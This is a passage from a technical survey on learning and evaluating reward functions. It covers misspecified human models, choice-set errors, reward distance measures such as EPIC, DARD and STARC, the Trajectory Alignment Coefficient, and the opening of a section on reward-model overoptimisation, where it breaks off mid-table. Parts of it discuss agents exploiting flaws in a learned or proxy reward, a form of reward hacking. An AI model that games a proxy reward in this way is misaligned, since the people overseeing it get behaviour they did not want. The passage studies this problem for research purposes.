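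The experiment also shows the planner-reward ambiguity in practice. When Shah and colleagues removed the joint algorithm's initial estimates and trained the network and the rewards together from scratch, the inferred rewards were almost worthless. Yet this version best predicted what the optimal demonstrator would do in new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Return from the inferred reward |
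|---|---|---|
| Joint training from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Joint algorithm | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The two orders were also exactly opposite for each of the five consistent but biased demonstrators. Several actions are often equally good, which lowers all the prediction scores and may explain part of the exact planner's low score. Even so, a researcher who chose the method that best predicted held-out behaviour would have chosen the one with the worst reward.

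### Assuming the wrong bias

If learning the planner is difficult, researchers could instead write down a plausible bias and accept that it will be partly wrong. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied how much such errors matter. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation for a perfect planner:

V(s) = max over actions of the average of [r + γV(next situation)]

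Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different biases. Replacing the maximum with a softer version adds noise, and changing the probabilities in the average gives optimism or an illusion of control. Shrinking large rewards and weighting losses more heavily gives loss aversion, and a lower γ gives short-sightedness.

In small random problems with 64 possible rewards, researchers calculated the exact probability of each reward after a demonstration. They measured error as −log of the probability given to the true reward. Giving all 64 rewards equal probability produces an error of log 64, or about 4.2. A method that becomes confident in the wrong reward can do worse. For example, if it gives the true reward a probability of one in a thousand, its error is 6.9.

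When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased demonstrators as noisily rational, the results were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the demonstrations. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning range. Under a noisily rational model, this choice implies that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one. Knowing the type of bias, but not its strength, was often enough to do much better than the noisily rational model. Using a model with a different form of short-sightedness from the demonstrator's also helped.

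Biased people can be more informative than perfect planners. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, guessing gives a log loss of log 4, or about 1.39. Demonstrations from a driver that planned seven steps ahead reduced the loss only to 1.38, because this driver merged between two other cars whatever its reward. A driver that planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if its reward gave enough weight to speed, and its demonstrations reduced the loss to 0.69. A test with a perfect simulated demonstrator therefore may not show the best result a method can achieve.

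These figures are for a method that is given the driver's planning range. Chan and colleagues simulated everyone because they would not know real people's true rewards. Asking people to report their rewards would not solve this, since biases may affect the reports too.

### Options the person never considered

A method can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

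Experiments tested such errors in grids with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best route from one set of routes, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it came from a different set. Regret here is the true return lost relative to a robot that knew the person's real options, so it is negative if the mistake happens to help.

| Best route | How the robot's assumed set differs from the person's | Mean regret |
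|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Leaves out some of the person's routes | 0.04 |
| In both sets | Adds routes | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | Adds routes | 0.228 |
| Only in the robot's set | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.059 |

Median regret was 0 in every row, so the high average in the last row came from a few very bad cases, with regret as high as 24.7. In those cases, the person had only poor routes available and chose the least bad one, which was the worst of all the routes the robot thought possible. The robot therefore concluded that the person wanted a long walk through lava, when the opposite was true.

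Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because the worst cases arise when the robot leaves out options the person had. Comparisons between two clips largely avoid the problem because the researcher chooses both options, although a labeller may still overlook something in one clip.

### How accurate a human model has to be

Every human model contains some error, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a small one can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the difference between the real person and the model by KL divergence, which is 0 when both give every action the same probability. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person who is as close to the model as they like in every situation, but whose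 inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest squared distance between two possible parameter settings, so it can be arbitrarily large if the parameters are unbounded.

The construction gives the person a slight bias towards exactly the actions in the data. If a demonstrator steered at 12.3 degrees, this person is far more likely than the model predicts to choose an angle within a tiny interval around 12.3, but only under certain rewards. These intervals are so narrow that the overall probabilities barely change, but every observation falls inside one. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since few real biases would affect the recorded actions but not almost identical ones.

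Under stronger conditions, they prove a reassuring bound:

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence is measured at the true reward, in the situations the person reaches. The proof of the error bound requires that exactly one reward fits the data best. It also requires strong log-concavity, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards by at least a fixed amount, c, as the reward's parameters change. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter grows cannot become more attractive again as the parameter grows further. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they give a simple navigation task that violates it. When both requirements hold, with c = 1 and a divergence of 0.05, the average squared error is at most 0.1, and halving the divergence halves the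 bound.

The researchers tested the idea on people using Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They trained a network to imitate ten human players. They then inferred the pad's position, the only unknown in the reward, using human models that ranged from a near-optimal player to the imitation network. The closer the model was to that network, the smaller the error in the inferred position. This is encouraging, but a reward with one unknown number leaves little room for the ambiguities that arise in rewards with more unknowns.

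Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise both the assumption that a single reward fits best and the use of distance between parameters to measure error. The assumption rarely holds, because several rewards usually fit the same behaviour equally well. The distance can mislead, because multiplying a reward by 100 puts it far from the original without changing which policy is best. A very small reward and its negative are also close together, yet they lead to opposite behaviour.

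Earlier, Skalse and Abate (2023) asked in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* which errors each standard human model can tolerate with unlimited data. The table includes maximum causal entropy, which assumes that people value some randomness in their behaviour as well as reward.

| Human model | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still rank all policies correctly |
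|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness, and others with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about the effects of actions. The 2024 paper shows that even a tiny error in either can produce a reward with almost nothing in common with the true one.

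For example, suppose a person discounts by 0.991 per step and the method assumes 0.99. We can give each square on a map an arbitrary number Φ and add 0.99 × Φ(next square) − Φ(current square) to every reward. For someone who discounts by 0.99, these additions cancel along any route and don't change any decision. Under the method's assumption, the original and altered rewards are therefore equally good explanations. At the person's real discount factor, the additions leave −0.001 × Φ(next square) at each step. If one square has Φ = 1,000 and the rest have 0, the inferred reward may contain a false penalty of 1 point for every visit to that square.

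This is a worst case over all possible rewards. A method that considers only simple rewards, such as one number for the position of a landing pad, may exclude the false penalty. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions can help, but only if the true reward satisfies them. Under their own conditions, Hong and colleagues do limit the damage from a wrong discount factor, but the limit is very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, their formula allows a KL divergence of up to 400, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

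### A wrong proxy and short-sighted labels

Unlike the studies in this section, a repair method such as PBRR starts with a written reward, which may be wrong. The following returns for three policies, from a constructed example, show how a faulty proxy and a faulty human model can combine.

| Policy | True return | Early part | Late part | Wrong proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
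| B | 8 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

An agent trained on the wrong proxy chooses C, with a regret of 8. Faithful labellers judge by the true return and rank the policies A, B, C. Short-sighted labellers notice only the early part and rank them B, A, C. Suppose faithful labellers choose the better policy in 90% of all comparisons, while short-sighted labellers choose B over A in 60% of comparisons and choose either A or B over C in 90%.

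A full repair changes the proxy until it agrees with the majority of labels on every pair. A cautious repair keeps the proxy's order for a pair unless at least 70% of the labels contradict it. The table gives the regret of the policy that each reward ranks highest.

| Proxy | Labellers | No repair | Full repair | Cautious repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Faithful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Faithful | 8 | 0 | 0 |
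| Correct | Short-sighted | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong | Short-sighted | 8 | 2 | 2 |

With faithful labels, the full repair cuts the wrong proxy's regret from 8 to 0. With short-sighted labels, it cuts that regret only to 2, and it raises a correct proxy's regret from 0 to 2. So whether short-sighted labels are worth collecting depends on how bad the proxy was, which nobody knows in practice.

### Testing the faults apart or together

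Testing the proxy and the human model separately makes failures easy to interpret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues isolated errors in the proxy by giving PBRR a correct human model (second row of the table above). If regret had stayed at 8 in that test, the labellers could not have been the cause. The third row tests the human model alone and shows that the full repair lets short-sighted labellers spoil a good proxy.

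Testing for faults separately can miss failures that occur only when the faults are combined. The cautious repair has no regret in both separate tests, but its regret is 2 when the proxy is wrong and the labellers are short-sighted. A correct proxy ranks A above B, and the short-sighted labellers' 60% majority for B is too small to overturn that ranking. The wrong proxy already ranks B above A, so their labels agree with the error. PBRR's L⁺ penalty could have the same effect.

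A joint test, with both faults present, is closer to real use and would reveal this problem. But a regret of 2 alone isn't enough to tell whether to improve the labels, the proxy or the repair method. It also can't be used to choose between the two repairs, since they score the same in the last row.

Testing all four combinations makes it possible to calculate how much the faults add to each other:

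interaction = regret with both faults − regret with the wrong proxy only − regret with short-sighted labels only + regret with neither

For the full repair this is 2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 0, so the separate tests would have been enough to predict the joint result. For the cautious repair it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, so all of the regret comes from the combination. Any regret in the row with neither fault must come from something else, such as scarce data or a weak optimiser.

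When a method learns the human model as well as the reward, high regret may reflect missing information instead of a poor algorithm. For example, the ranking B, A, C could come from short-sighted people whose true reward favours A or from far-sighted people whose true reward favours B, and more labels on the same three policies would not show which. These methods therefore need to be tested again with some known-reward tasks. If people judge all the tasks in the same way and regret falls sharply, the original labels probably lacked the necessary information.

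It also helps to distinguish a wrong theory of how a person behaves from a network too weak to express the right one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) calls the first behavioural misspecification and the second statistical misspecification. Shah and colleagues changed both at once when they replaced a learned network with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour, so their results for noisy demonstrators are hard to interpret.

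Researchers could run the four combinations with people as well as programs. They would teach participants a reward, as in the delivery game, and use the participants' labels in place of the short-sighted ones. A program that followed the assumed human model exactly would supply the faithful labels. The difference between the two sets would include every way people depart from the assumed model, such as short-sightedness and judging by regret, not only the biases researchers thought to simulate.

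## Scoring a reward function without training an agent

Most of the tests so far judge a reward by the policy that an agent learns from it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. A bad result can come from a weak optimiser rather than a bad reward, and a reward that passes may still fail in a slightly different environment. Suppose a person prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A, so the reward passes. If a later version of the task blocks the way to A, the agent goes to C, even though the person prefers B.

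A good policy doesn't show that the learned reward is good, even in the original task. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) compares the sampler, the agent whose behaviour supplied the labelled clips, with a relearner, a new agent trained from scratch on the learned reward. It warns that the relearner may fail even though the sampler behaved well, and argues that a method with this weakness has learned a policy rather than a reward. One possible reason is that the sampler trained on a series of rewards, each suited to what it could do at the time, whereas the relearner trains only on the last one.

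Training a new agent on the learned reward is a worthwhile check if anyone plans to reuse that reward. In a similar test, new policies did well on PBRR's repaired rewards until longer training exposed a remaining error in the insulin task. But this check requires another training run, and someone still has to judge the new agent. Scores computed from the reward function itself avoid the training.

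### Different numbers, same behaviour

Comparing two reward functions number by number doesn't work, because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Gleave and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if

R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in situation s and ends up in s′, λ is any positive number, and Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each situation. Multiplying by λ changes the units. The other two terms are called potential shaping. Designers often use them as hints, for example by setting Φ higher near a destination so that each step closer earns an immediate reward.

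These are the additions from the earlier example of a wrong discount factor. With the right discount factor, γ, they cancel over a run, because a step into a situation adds γΦ and the next step, discounted by γ, subtracts the same amount. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(last situation) − Φ(first situation) remains. If γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The agent cannot change the second term, which depends only on where it started, so the best policy stays the same.

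Average error on test data can also be misleading, because a rare mistake barely changes it but can determine what the agent does. Suppose a learned reward is exactly right except in one situation, where it gives 10 points instead of 0. If that situation makes up one in every 10,000 test steps, the average error is only 0.001. But if the true reward never exceeds 1 point per step and the agent can stay in that situation, an agent that maximizes the learned reward will stay there forever and get no true reward.

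### EPIC

The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave and colleagues introduced, removes shaping and scale before it compares two rewards. It has three steps:

1. Convert each reward R to a standard form C(R), which cancels any shaping.
2. Calculate both standard forms on a broad sample of moves, the coverage distribution, and find their correlation ρ.
3. Turn the correlation into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

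The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. Raising Φ(s) lowers the reward for every move out of s by the same amount, so subtracting the average reward for leaving s removes the effect. The term for s′ removes the effect of Φ(s′) in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

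For example, a van is either at the depot or at a customer. Reward 1 gives 1 point for each step that ends with the van at the customer. Reward 2 doubles this and adds shaping, with Φ = 4 at the customer, Φ = 0 at the depot and γ = 0.5.

| Move | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Standard form of reward 1 | Standard form of reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Depot to customer | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
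| Customer to depot | 0 | −4 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Customer to customer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The original rewards have a correlation of 0.71. In standard form, reward 2 is twice reward 1, so their correlation is 1 and the distance between them is 0.

Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on policy regret:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K measures how much more often the best policies for the two rewards make any particular move than the coverage sample does. The limit applies even in untested environments, as long as the sample covers the moves that matter there. But it can be very loose. On a grid with 25 squares and 4 actions, a uniform sample guarantees only that K is at most 2,500. With K = 2,500, ‖R‖ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 4 million times the distance. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, regret can never exceed 200, so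 the limit is informative only when the distance is below 0.00005.

A large EPIC distance doesn't imply high regret either. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves the agent to a random place regardless of its action. Every policy then has the same expected return, so no reward function can cause regret.

### Moves that cannot happen

Because EPIC draws situations independently, it often needs the reward for an impossible move. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A handwritten formula usually gives a sensible reward for such a move, but a learned network wasn't trained on anything like it, so its output is arbitrary. EPIC includes that output in its averages.

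Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose the moves:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a situation that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The last term may still pair situations that don't quite follow each other, but they are close together. In two physics simulators, one with several agents navigating and one with a robot arm, DARD predicted policy performance significantly better than EPIC for learned rewards.

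The choice between the two depends on how much the robot or its environment might change. If the robot will work in the same building with the same motors, the reward it would get for teleporting is irrelevant. If the environment may change a great deal, moves that are impossible today could become possible, and EPIC at least takes them into account.

### The regret guarantee of STARC

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) object in *STARC* that EPIC's limit on regret depends on the size of the reward, which can be large because of moves that rarely happen. A regret of 5 points is serious if the gap between the best and worst policies is 6 points, but trivial if it is 6,000. Their STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distances therefore measure regret relative to that gap.

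They also ignore a further difference that never affects behaviour. In the lottery described earlier, a ticket took away 1 point and had a one in a thousand chance of adding 100. A reward that charges a flat 0.9 points for every ticket has the same average, so it ranks all policies in the same way. EPIC and DARD don't remove this difference, but STARC does. One version uses

c(R)(s, a) = average over next situations of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

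V(s) is the return that some fixed policy, such as one that moves at random, would earn starting from s. The result is how much better action a is than that policy's usual behaviour. It resembles the optimal advantage, which can be mistaken for a reward in preference learning, but it compares a with a fixed policy instead of the best one. The method then scales both results to the same size and measures the distance d between them.

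Suppose the learned reward rates policy B at least as highly as policy A. Skalse and colleagues prove that

true return of A − true return of B ≤ U × (best true return − worst true return) × d

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. If U = 2 and d = 0.05, and commutes in the traffic example range from 10 to 40 minutes, then replacing one policy with another that the learned reward prefers can lengthen the commute by 3 minutes at most. This covers any two policies, so it still holds if the optimiser stops early. There is also a guarantee in the other direction: if d is large, some pair of policies exists for which the learned reward's preference is costly. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret, and any other measure with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

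Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a STARC distance that measured size in the same way. These rewards were not learned from data, so DARD's main advantage could not appear in this test. In one case, changing how EPIC measures size and distance reduced its correlation to 0.05.

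The guarantee is harder to use in a realistic simulator. The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and in other settings the distance has to be estimated from samples. Skalse and colleagues estimated it for a simulated arm that reaches for a target, using several hand-made rewards. An equivalent reward should have a distance of 0 from the true one, but its estimate was 0.90. They attribute the excess to sampling noise, which always increases the estimate. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward. The order is right, so the estimates could still help to choose the best of several rewards, but putting 0.90 into the formula would not give a useful limit on regret.

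### No true reward, no distance

EPIC, DARD and STARC all measure the distance from a learned reward to the true one. They can validate a method on a benchmark whose designers wrote the true reward, but they cannot check a learned reward in use, where nobody has the true reward to compare it with. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks.

The first of two proposed partial remedies is to learn several rewards with different methods or data and see which ones lie close together, on the grounds that a larger cluster is more likely to be right. This works if the methods make different mistakes. If all the rewards were learned from people who watched the same camera view of the highway, they may all favour blocking the ramp.

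The second approach is to build one good substitute. If the substitute is within a distance ε of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the substitute plus ε. This saves effort when the true reward exists but is hard to consult, for example because each query takes an expert's time. But finding ε requires the true reward, so when there isn't one, evaluators have to trust the substitute without being able to check it.

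### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the true reward with a person's rankings. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) compares how the person and the reward function order the same pairs of runs:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number that they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ranks as tied, and Y is the number that only the person ranks as tied. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. It is a version of Kendall's tau, a standard measure of how well two rankings match.

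Suppose a traffic planner compares five pairs of runs, and mean speed agrees with the planner on four of them. It reverses the fifth, which sets a car that merges against a car that blocks the ramp. Then P = 4, Q = 1 and there are no ties, so

TAC = (4 − 1) / √(5 × 5) = 0.6

If the reward function had instead given the fifth pair equal returns, the score would be 4/√(5 × 4), or 0.89. Without ties, TAC is twice the share of correct pairs minus 1, so a score of 0.6 means 80% were right. Five pairs are too few for much confidence, because a reward function that ordered pairs by coin toss would score 0.6 or more 19% of the time. With 15 pairs, that chance falls to about 2%.

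Like EPIC, TAC gives the same score to a reward and a shaped version of it, but only if the runs being compared start in the same state or have the same distribution of starting states. Shaping subtracts Φ of the starting state from the return of a long run. If two runs have returns of 10 and 8 and start in states where Φ is 0 and −5, their shaped returns are 10 and 13, which reverses their order.

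The person can also compare gambles over runs. Muslimani and colleagues describe a reward under which a safe drive is worth 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. These three outcomes are in a sensible order. But a driver who crashes one time in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above staying parked. Most people would not, and comparing single runs would never reveal the disagreement.

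### Pass or fail with a few questions

TAC measures a degree of agreement, whereas some earlier tests, including the verification methods Brown and colleagues published in 2021, give only a yes or no. Muslimani and colleagues criticise those methods for defining alignment only in terms of the best policy. That is a limitation if the agent learns while it works, since its behaviour will be imperfect for much of the time.

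A pass-or-fail test can be very short when the reward has a simple form. Suppose the score of a van's route is its minutes plus w times its tolls, where w is the person's dislike of paying and lower scores are better. The van's chosen route takes 14 minutes with a toll of 4. A free road takes 20 minutes, so the chosen route is better only if w is below 1.5. A motorway takes 12 minutes with a toll of 12, so the chosen route is better only if w is above 0.25. Every other route on the map also sets an upper or a lower limit on w. Only the tightest upper and lower limits matter, so two questions are enough however many routes there are.

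The saving depends on strong conditions. Minutes and tolls must be the only things the person cares about, the costs must add up in this way, and the person must answer both questions correctly. A new map can also change which questions matter. If the person cares about noise near a school, the van could pass the test and still take a route they dislike.

### Choosing and tuning rewards with the score

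Muslimani and colleagues tested whether TAC helps people who design rewards. They asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a small task in which practitioners had previously struggled to write good rewards. With TAC, they picked a reward that produced good policies 41% more often than when they saw only the reward functions. Their reported mental workload also fell by a factor of 1.5, and 82% of them preferred having the score.

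Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one, so in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to each set the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and labelled 148 pairs of clips, 15 of which were shown to the participants. After every change to the weights, five participants saw the new return of each clip, and the other six saw both the returns and the TAC score.

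The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and recorded how often they touched down on the landing pad.

| | With TAC | Without TAC |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Average success rate | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Standard error | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Average number of adjustments | 44 | 50 |

The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), and the group with TAC reported a 30% lower workload. But an average of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20 across five people is possible only if one person succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more of those five had succeeded, the gap would have been considerably smaller.

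TAC gave participants no new information here, because the other group could have counted the correctly ordered pairs themselves. It probably helped by saving participants that work after every change. A single number makes it obvious when a reward function is a sixth of the way from perfect to useless, which is hard to see in 30 separate returns. Whether the agents landed was also a fair test of the score, because landing takes more than agreeing with the expert about 15 pairs.

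### Training on the score itself

Adjusting weights more than 40 times is laborious, so Muslimani and colleagues also turned TAC into a training objective. The count of correct pairs jumps when two runs change places, which gives a learning algorithm no slope to follow. Soft-TAC uses a smooth curve instead:

loss = 1 − average of [y × tanh(α(R(A) − R(B)))]

Here y is 1 if the person prefers A and −1 if they prefer B, and α sets how sharply the curve rises. As α grows, the average approaches TAC.

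Soft-TAC differs from cross-entropy mainly in that it limits how much a misordered pair can add to the loss, to a maximum of 2. With α = 1, if the network rates the worse run 1 point higher, the pair adds 1.31 to the cross-entropy loss and 1.76 to the Soft-TAC loss. If it rates the worse run 10 points higher, the pair adds 10 to the cross-entropy loss but only 2 to the Soft-TAC loss. A few wrong labels therefore harm the learned reward less. But the Soft-TAC curve is almost flat near this limit, so training does little to correct a large error in the reward even when the label is right.

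Muslimani and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large α, wrong labels don't change which reward is best under Soft-TAC, as long as every pair has a less than 50% chance of being mislabeled and some available reward fits all the correct labels. The first condition allows more errors on hard pairs than on easy ones, but not errors that most people share. If 83% of labels for clumsy but effective movements are wrong, as in the earlier example of simulated teachers, Soft-TAC has no protection against learning to reward smoothness.

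In Lunar Lander and two other simulated control tasks, rewards trained with Soft-TAC did at least as well as those trained with cross-entropy. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the Soft-TAC rewards produced more distinct driving styles. A reward trained with Soft-TAC will have a high TAC on its own training pairs, so evaluating it requires pairs that were not used in training.

### Rewards from imagined runs

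Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used TAC in 2026 to evaluate Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method for cases where running even a bad policy is too slow or dangerous. EARS learns a reward without observing any behaviour in the environment:

1. Two copies of a language model, Gemini 3, discuss the task, one as a stakeholder and one as a facilitator. They write a short list of features as computer code, such as the share of people in a critical condition, with a plausible range for each.
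2. The method invents runs by drawing a total for each feature at random from its range. A labeller might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules.
3. It picks the pair on which the rewards that are still plausible disagree most, gets a label, and repeats. The two runs differ in at most two features, to make the choice easier.
4. It fits a weight to each feature.

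Many imagined runs could never happen, but they can still show how a person trades one feature against another. Runs drawn from the simulator's raw observations worked much worse. In the insulin task, TAC fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one hidden reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 for another.

The tests used the pandemic, insulin and traffic simulators, with two hidden rewards for each. To score a learned reward, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took 500 real runs from different stages of training on the hidden reward and compared how the learned and hidden rewards ranked them. The hidden reward provides the ranking that a person provides in TAC. They chose this method over policy regret because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation and finding the best policy is intractable.

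In one set of tests, the labels came from the hidden reward. The hidden reward scores real steps, but an imagined run is only a list of totals. The researchers therefore fitted a second function that reproduces the hidden reward's ranking from the totals, and used it to label the imagined runs. They fitted it to the same 500 runs they later used for scoring. EARS never saw those runs, but its labels carried information about their correct order, so its scores in these tests are probably somewhat too high. The same problem affects the finding that EARS needed no more labels than methods that learned from real runs.

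The other tests avoid this problem. In them, a language model read a written description of the goals and labelled the imagined runs, with a majority vote over three answers per pair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared two kinds of description. A language model wrote the privileged description after reading the code of the hidden reward. For the pandemic, this description specifies that one more person in a hundred in a critical condition is as bad as the strictest level of lockdown. The realistic description is closer to what a careful official might write. Its goals are to keep critical cases low and to avoid tightening the rules when infections are low, but it doesn't specify how much weight each goal has relative to the others.

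As a baseline, a language model read the same description and wrote a reward function directly. The table gives the average TAC over three repetitions for four of the six hidden rewards.

| Hidden reward | Realistic: written directly | Realistic: EARS | Privileged: written directly | Privileged: EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, mostly health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, mostly cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
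| Pandemic, no political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic, mean speed | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Asking the model to compare outcomes usually worked better than asking it to write the formula directly, most clearly where the direct method did badly. Describing the goals in more detail helped the direct method surprisingly little. For the health-based insulin reward, it scored 0.16 with no description of the goals and 0.21 with the privileged description, a difference well within the variation between repetitions.

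The two remaining rewards were harder. One adds a political cost to the pandemic task, and the other adds safe distances and gentle acceleration to the traffic task. Even with the privileged description, EARS scored only 0.32 and 0.20 on them. With the realistic description of the traffic reward, EARS did worse than the direct method.

The realistic descriptions are also less realistic than they sound. A language model wrote them from a summary of the hidden reward, so they mention the right considerations, which a real official might forget. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge imagined runs sensibly, and recommend a study with experts.

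### One wrong run at the top

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that TAC is more informative than policy regret in one respect, since it covers the ranking of all the runs and not only the top. But an agent trained for long enough looks for the top. Ranking 500 runs involves 124,750 pairs. Suppose a learned reward orders 499 of the runs perfectly but puts the worst run first. Only the 499 pairs that include this run are wrong, so

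TAC = 1 − 2 × 499/124,750 = 0.992

An agent that could choose among these runs would choose the worst one. Conversely, a reward that ranks the best run first and orders the rest at random has a TAC close to 0, yet it leads to the best available behaviour.

The choice of runs makes this worse. The 500 runs came from agents training on the hidden reward, so the agents were not trained to exploit flaws in the learned one. In the traffic task, they might never block the ramp for a whole run. A learned reward that rates blocking too highly could then get a perfect score, because no pair would include that behaviour. The 2026 Lunar Lander study reduced this risk by taking its clips from agents trained on several different rewards.

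A low TAC is a reason to reject a reward function before spending compute on training, particularly if the person's labels are reliable and the runs are varied. If the TAC is high, the expert should still rank the new agent's runs against the old ones after training. For the planner with five pairs, that means adding more runs like the one that mean speed misranked.

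## Large models in place of human judges

An expert can rank an agent's runs at the end of training, but not at hundreds of points during it. Language model researchers therefore often use a large reward model as the judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this set-up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to measure how far training can optimize a policy for a learned reward before the policy's answers get worse.

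### A reward model declared to be the truth

The experiment follows the usual procedure for training a chatbot, with a network in place of the people:

1. Take a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treat its scores as the truth. This is the gold reward model.
2. Sample pairs of answers from a language model. The gold model labels 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer it scores higher.
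3. Train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, and keep the rest for testing. These are the proxies.
4. Optimise a language model against one proxy, and score its answers with the gold model.

The gold model has the same role as the hidden reward in simulated control tasks, but it can score any text, which a hand-written formula can't easily do. All the networks were versions of GPT-3, so the sizes and scores come from an earlier generation of models, but researchers still use the procedure.

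### Best-of-N sampling and KL divergence

The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers to a prompt from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning updates it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved from the original policy with the KL divergence:

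KL = average of log(P_new(answer) / P_old(answer)), over answers from the new policy

It grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that used to be rare. For best-of-N sampling it has a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

If N = 1,000, the KL is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91. The first term is large because choosing from 1,000 answers makes the highest-scoring ones almost 1,000 times as likely. The second term corrects for the winner often scoring a little below the top.

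### How the gold score rises and falls

At first, optimising against a proxy raises both scores. After a certain point the proxy score keeps rising and the gold score falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. With d = √KL, and the original policy's score set to 0, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early improvement and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement later. Both are fitted and can depend on the proxy's size and training data. The table shows the best-of-N curve for the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

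| N | KL | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
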